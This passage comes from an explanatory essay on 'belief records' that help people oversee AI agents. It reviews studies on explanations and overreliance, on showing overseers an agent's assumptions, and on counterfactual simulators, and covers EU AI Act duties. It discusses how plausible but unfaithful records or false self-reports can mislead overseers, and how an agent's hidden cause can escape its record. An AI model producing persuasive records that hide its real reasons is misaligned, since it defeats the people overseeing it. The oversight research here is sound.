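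A record placed beside the full history gives the least assurance that it affects what the agent does, since the agent can ignore it. Ignoring the record can protect the agent from a false entry, as it did the stronger Gemini model. The more tightly a record controls the agent, the more damage a false entry can do, so a designer who restricts an agent to its record also has to give it a way to question and correct the entries.

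## Do belief records help the people who oversee AI systems?

Even if the server agent's record accurately reports why it postponed the upgrade, someone still has to notice that assumption A1 is false. An overseer could use the record to do that, to predict whether the agent will postpone again next week, or to decide whether to overrule it. Researchers have measured how well people do similar tasks with other kinds of explanation, but no study seems to have compared people who had a belief record, with its statements, assumptions and links, to people who had none. In the closest study, seeing a list of an agent's assumptions didn't help people catch more of its mistakes.

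### Explanations that make people agree

Early research tested whether explanations made people more likely to accept a program's advice. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had twenty practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system, which offered three kinds of explanation. A trace listed the program's steps, as MYCIN did for doctors; a justification gave the reason for a step; and a strategy explanation described the overall approach. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected the same in other fields where advice is hard to check, but accepting bad advice also does the most harm in those fields.

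*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer and gave its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

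The researchers chose problems on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In earlier studies the AI had usually been much more accurate, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. In one, people detected fake reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87%.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw its recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted reasons for its answer scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure made people agree with it less often but did not improve their overall accuracy.

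Many of these explanations were written to support an answer. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote arguments for wrong options. A faithful record might expose a mistake that such an argument would hide, but a record that is merely plausible could persuade an overseer as easily as the argument could.

### Making mistakes cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance, or accepting wrong advice, is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against how much a mistake would matter. In five experiments with 731 people, an AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error.

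The path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest (50 by 50 squares). Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. Overreliance also fell when the researchers raised the reward for each correct answer from one cent to fifty.

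The sentence "the test server matches the live server" is more like the written directions than the blue line, because the overseer would have to inspect both machines to check it. If the record showed the two database versions next to A1 and marked the difference, the overseer could see the mistake at once. However, the designer of the server agent's record has to guess which differences between the servers might matter, whereas the researchers knew where the walls were.

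### Showing people an agent's assumptions

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Twelve people first used it for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which only two participants noticed.

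The researchers then tested three types of summary of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three designs, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of this gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

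In a controlled study, twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. For four answers they saw the agent's ordinary record of its steps, and for the other four they also saw its requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence.

| Result | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
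| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the other figures in the paper. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected when they saw only the ordinary record. With the list, people found errors faster but didn't find more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one.

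All these differences are uncertain because the study had only twelve participants. The new display also added highlighting and links to websites, so its effects may not come from the assumptions alone. The more important limitation is that the researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick. A faithful belief record would have the same weakness, because it would include the agent's false beliefs. One participant, who was willing to accept a result, said "the assumptions make sense to me as well".

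Making people look for the assumptions themselves may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some answered what-if questions about changing a step, some answered both, and some neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. The server agent's program could ask the overseer what the decision depends on before displaying A1 and A2.

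Another option is to let people edit the system's assumptions. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) reports that participants felt more in control of an AI data analyst when they could change its assumptions and planned actions. But an overseer who feels in control may still miss an error.

### Following the reasoning and predicting the next action

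A structured record isn't necessarily easier to check than a paragraph. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people six formats of reasoning from GPT-5, some with a planted error. With plain step-by-step text, participants located the error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported one in 7.7% of the correct texts. When the text began with an explicit plan, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, though slightly more people preferred this version. Length, wording and the mix of problems with planted errors also varied between formats, so structure may not be the only reason for the gap.

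In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured whether people could predict what an agent would do next. They fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no tests, to the behaviour of a simulated search-and-rescue agent. For each action, a language model turned the tests that led to it into a short explanation. Twenty-nine people predicted the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation.

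The odds of a correct prediction were four times as high with the language model's explanations as with none. Someone who would be right half the time without an explanation would therefore be right 80% of the time with one. The odds were also 18 times as high as when people saw the same tests in a plain list, which suggests that the list was worse than no explanation. A human expert's explanations did about as well as the language model's. This is good evidence that a structured record can help people predict an agent, provided that someone rewrites it for them.

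But rewriting can introduce errors, and the participants couldn't reliably identify false statements. They liked explanations based on samples of the agent's past behaviour about as much, although these led to much worse predictions. The decision tree only imitates the agent, so a useful prediction doesn't show that the tree contains the agent's reasons.

### Switching an assumption off

People can also experiment with a record. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for intelligence analysts that logs where each piece of information came from. The tool uses labels like de Kleer's to identify which sources and operations are enough to support each conclusion.

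In one invented example, evidence from a cargo ship's own transponder, a shipping news report and a social media post supports the conclusion that the ship, the Lady Ada, was in the United States. An analyst switches off everything the ship reports about itself, and the conclusion still has support. When the analyst also switches off the program that picks out names in text, the conclusion loses its support. The news report and the post both depended on that program, although they looked like separate sources.

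With such a tool, the server agent's overseer could switch off A1, A2 or everything learned from the test server at once. An analyst can also give a document a low confidence score, and the tool then scores later conclusions by taking the minimum, maximum or average of the scores they rest on. None of these rules raises confidence in a conclusion when several independent sources agree. Friedman and colleagues leave that to more sophisticated methods.

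The tool's developers had not tested it on users, and they warn that it becomes misleading if any program fails to log its work accurately and completely. The tool works out what the record would still support if an entry changed. An overseer can find out what the agent would do by editing the entry and rerunning the agent.

### Asking a simulator instead

An overseer can investigate an action without a belief record. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a method in which a language model queries a simulator. If a user asks why a self-driving car changed lanes, the model can have the simulator run the scene with another car removed, or with the self-driving car staying in its lane. The model uses each result to choose its next query and writes an explanation after at most ten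 rounds.

In one scene, another car cuts in and slows down to turn. The simulations showed that staying in lane would have meant losing speed, and the models correctly identified the other car's manoeuvre as the cause. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave the opposite explanation, that the other car had moved ahead and created space.

Across ten scenes, AXIS raised the rated correctness of explanations from all five language models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. However, another language model gave these ratings, and no people took part. Gyevnár and colleagues also reported AXIS's highest-rated explanation from any round, which gives it an advantage over a model with a single attempt. When the rating model used the explanations to predict the car's next action, its accuracy rose with AXIS for two of the five models and fell for three.

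AXIS did worst when the cause was hidden. In one scene, a car with priority stops, and the self-driving car infers that a third car must be coming from behind a building. The self-driving car stops because of a belief about something it can't see, and a belief record would list that belief. The models also tended to treat every driver as rational, so they never tested irrational behaviour.

A simulator could also reveal the server agent's Friday habit, which might not appear in any list of its beliefs, but only if someone thought to change the day. Using both methods makes sense because overseers can use the record to choose what to vary in the simulation, then see whether it makes a difference.

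### What European law requires

Some organisations will also need records for legal reasons. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. These rules usually wouldn't apply to the server agent, but they would apply to an agent that decided on loans.

| Article | What it requires | What a belief record would contribute |
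|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically logs events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor it | A dated history of changes could form part of the log, but the current list alone would not be enough |
| 14 | People can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and stay aware of the risk of overreliance | It could help them interpret the output, but they would need separate controls to stop the system |
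| 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects can get a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements | It could supply the AI's reasons, but not how the organisation used its output |

Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. Articles 12 and 14 were to apply from the same date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays Articles 12 and 14 until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. The proposal left the date for Article 86 unchanged.

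Data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some fully automated decisions. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

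None of these provisions requires a list of beliefs. A faithful record could help an organisation comply with the ruling, but a plausible list of reasons that played no part in the decision would not, because it would not describe the principles actually applied. The organisation would also have to shorten the record, because thousands of entries would be no more intelligible than the formula.

### Cutting a long record down to what mattered

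Readers need help finding the important entries. When Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to an answer, agreement was at most 0.37 for any format, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The natural first step is for a program to follow the stored links back from the decision and ignore every entry it doesn't reach. A record of 5,000 entries contains about 12.5 million pairs that an overseer might want to remove together. If the links lead from the decision to only twelve entries, there are 66 such pairs.

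The program can then rank the remaining entries by how much they matter. AXIS draws on a psychological theory that people prefer to explain an outcome by causes that accompany it across many similar situations. When a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the alcohol rather than the tree, because the driver would have crashed somewhere even without the tree, but would not have crashed sober. A simple way to apply this idea is to compare how likely the decision is with and without an entry, while the other entries vary.

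Suppose A1 and A2 are independent, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and O1 is certain. If A1 is true, the agent postpones. If A1 is false, it postpones only if A2 is true, which has a probability of 0.6. The effect of A1 is therefore 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the effect of A2 is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Both count as important, even though removing either one from Friday's record would leave the decision unchanged.

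The summary should show that A1 and A2 belong to separate arguments and mark both as unchecked. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study asked for something similar, with unverified requirements highlighted and assumptions listed in order of importance. Others wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found, which a list of beliefs can easily leave out.

A selection based on links will miss any cause that the record failed to link to the decision. To test for this, the overseer can remove any old plans and run the agent twice more, once with only the selected entries and once with only the others. If the selection is complete, the agent should postpone in the first run and go ahead in the second. If it postpones in both, something else is enough to make it wait, either an entry the program left out of the selection or a cause outside the record, such as the Friday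 habit.
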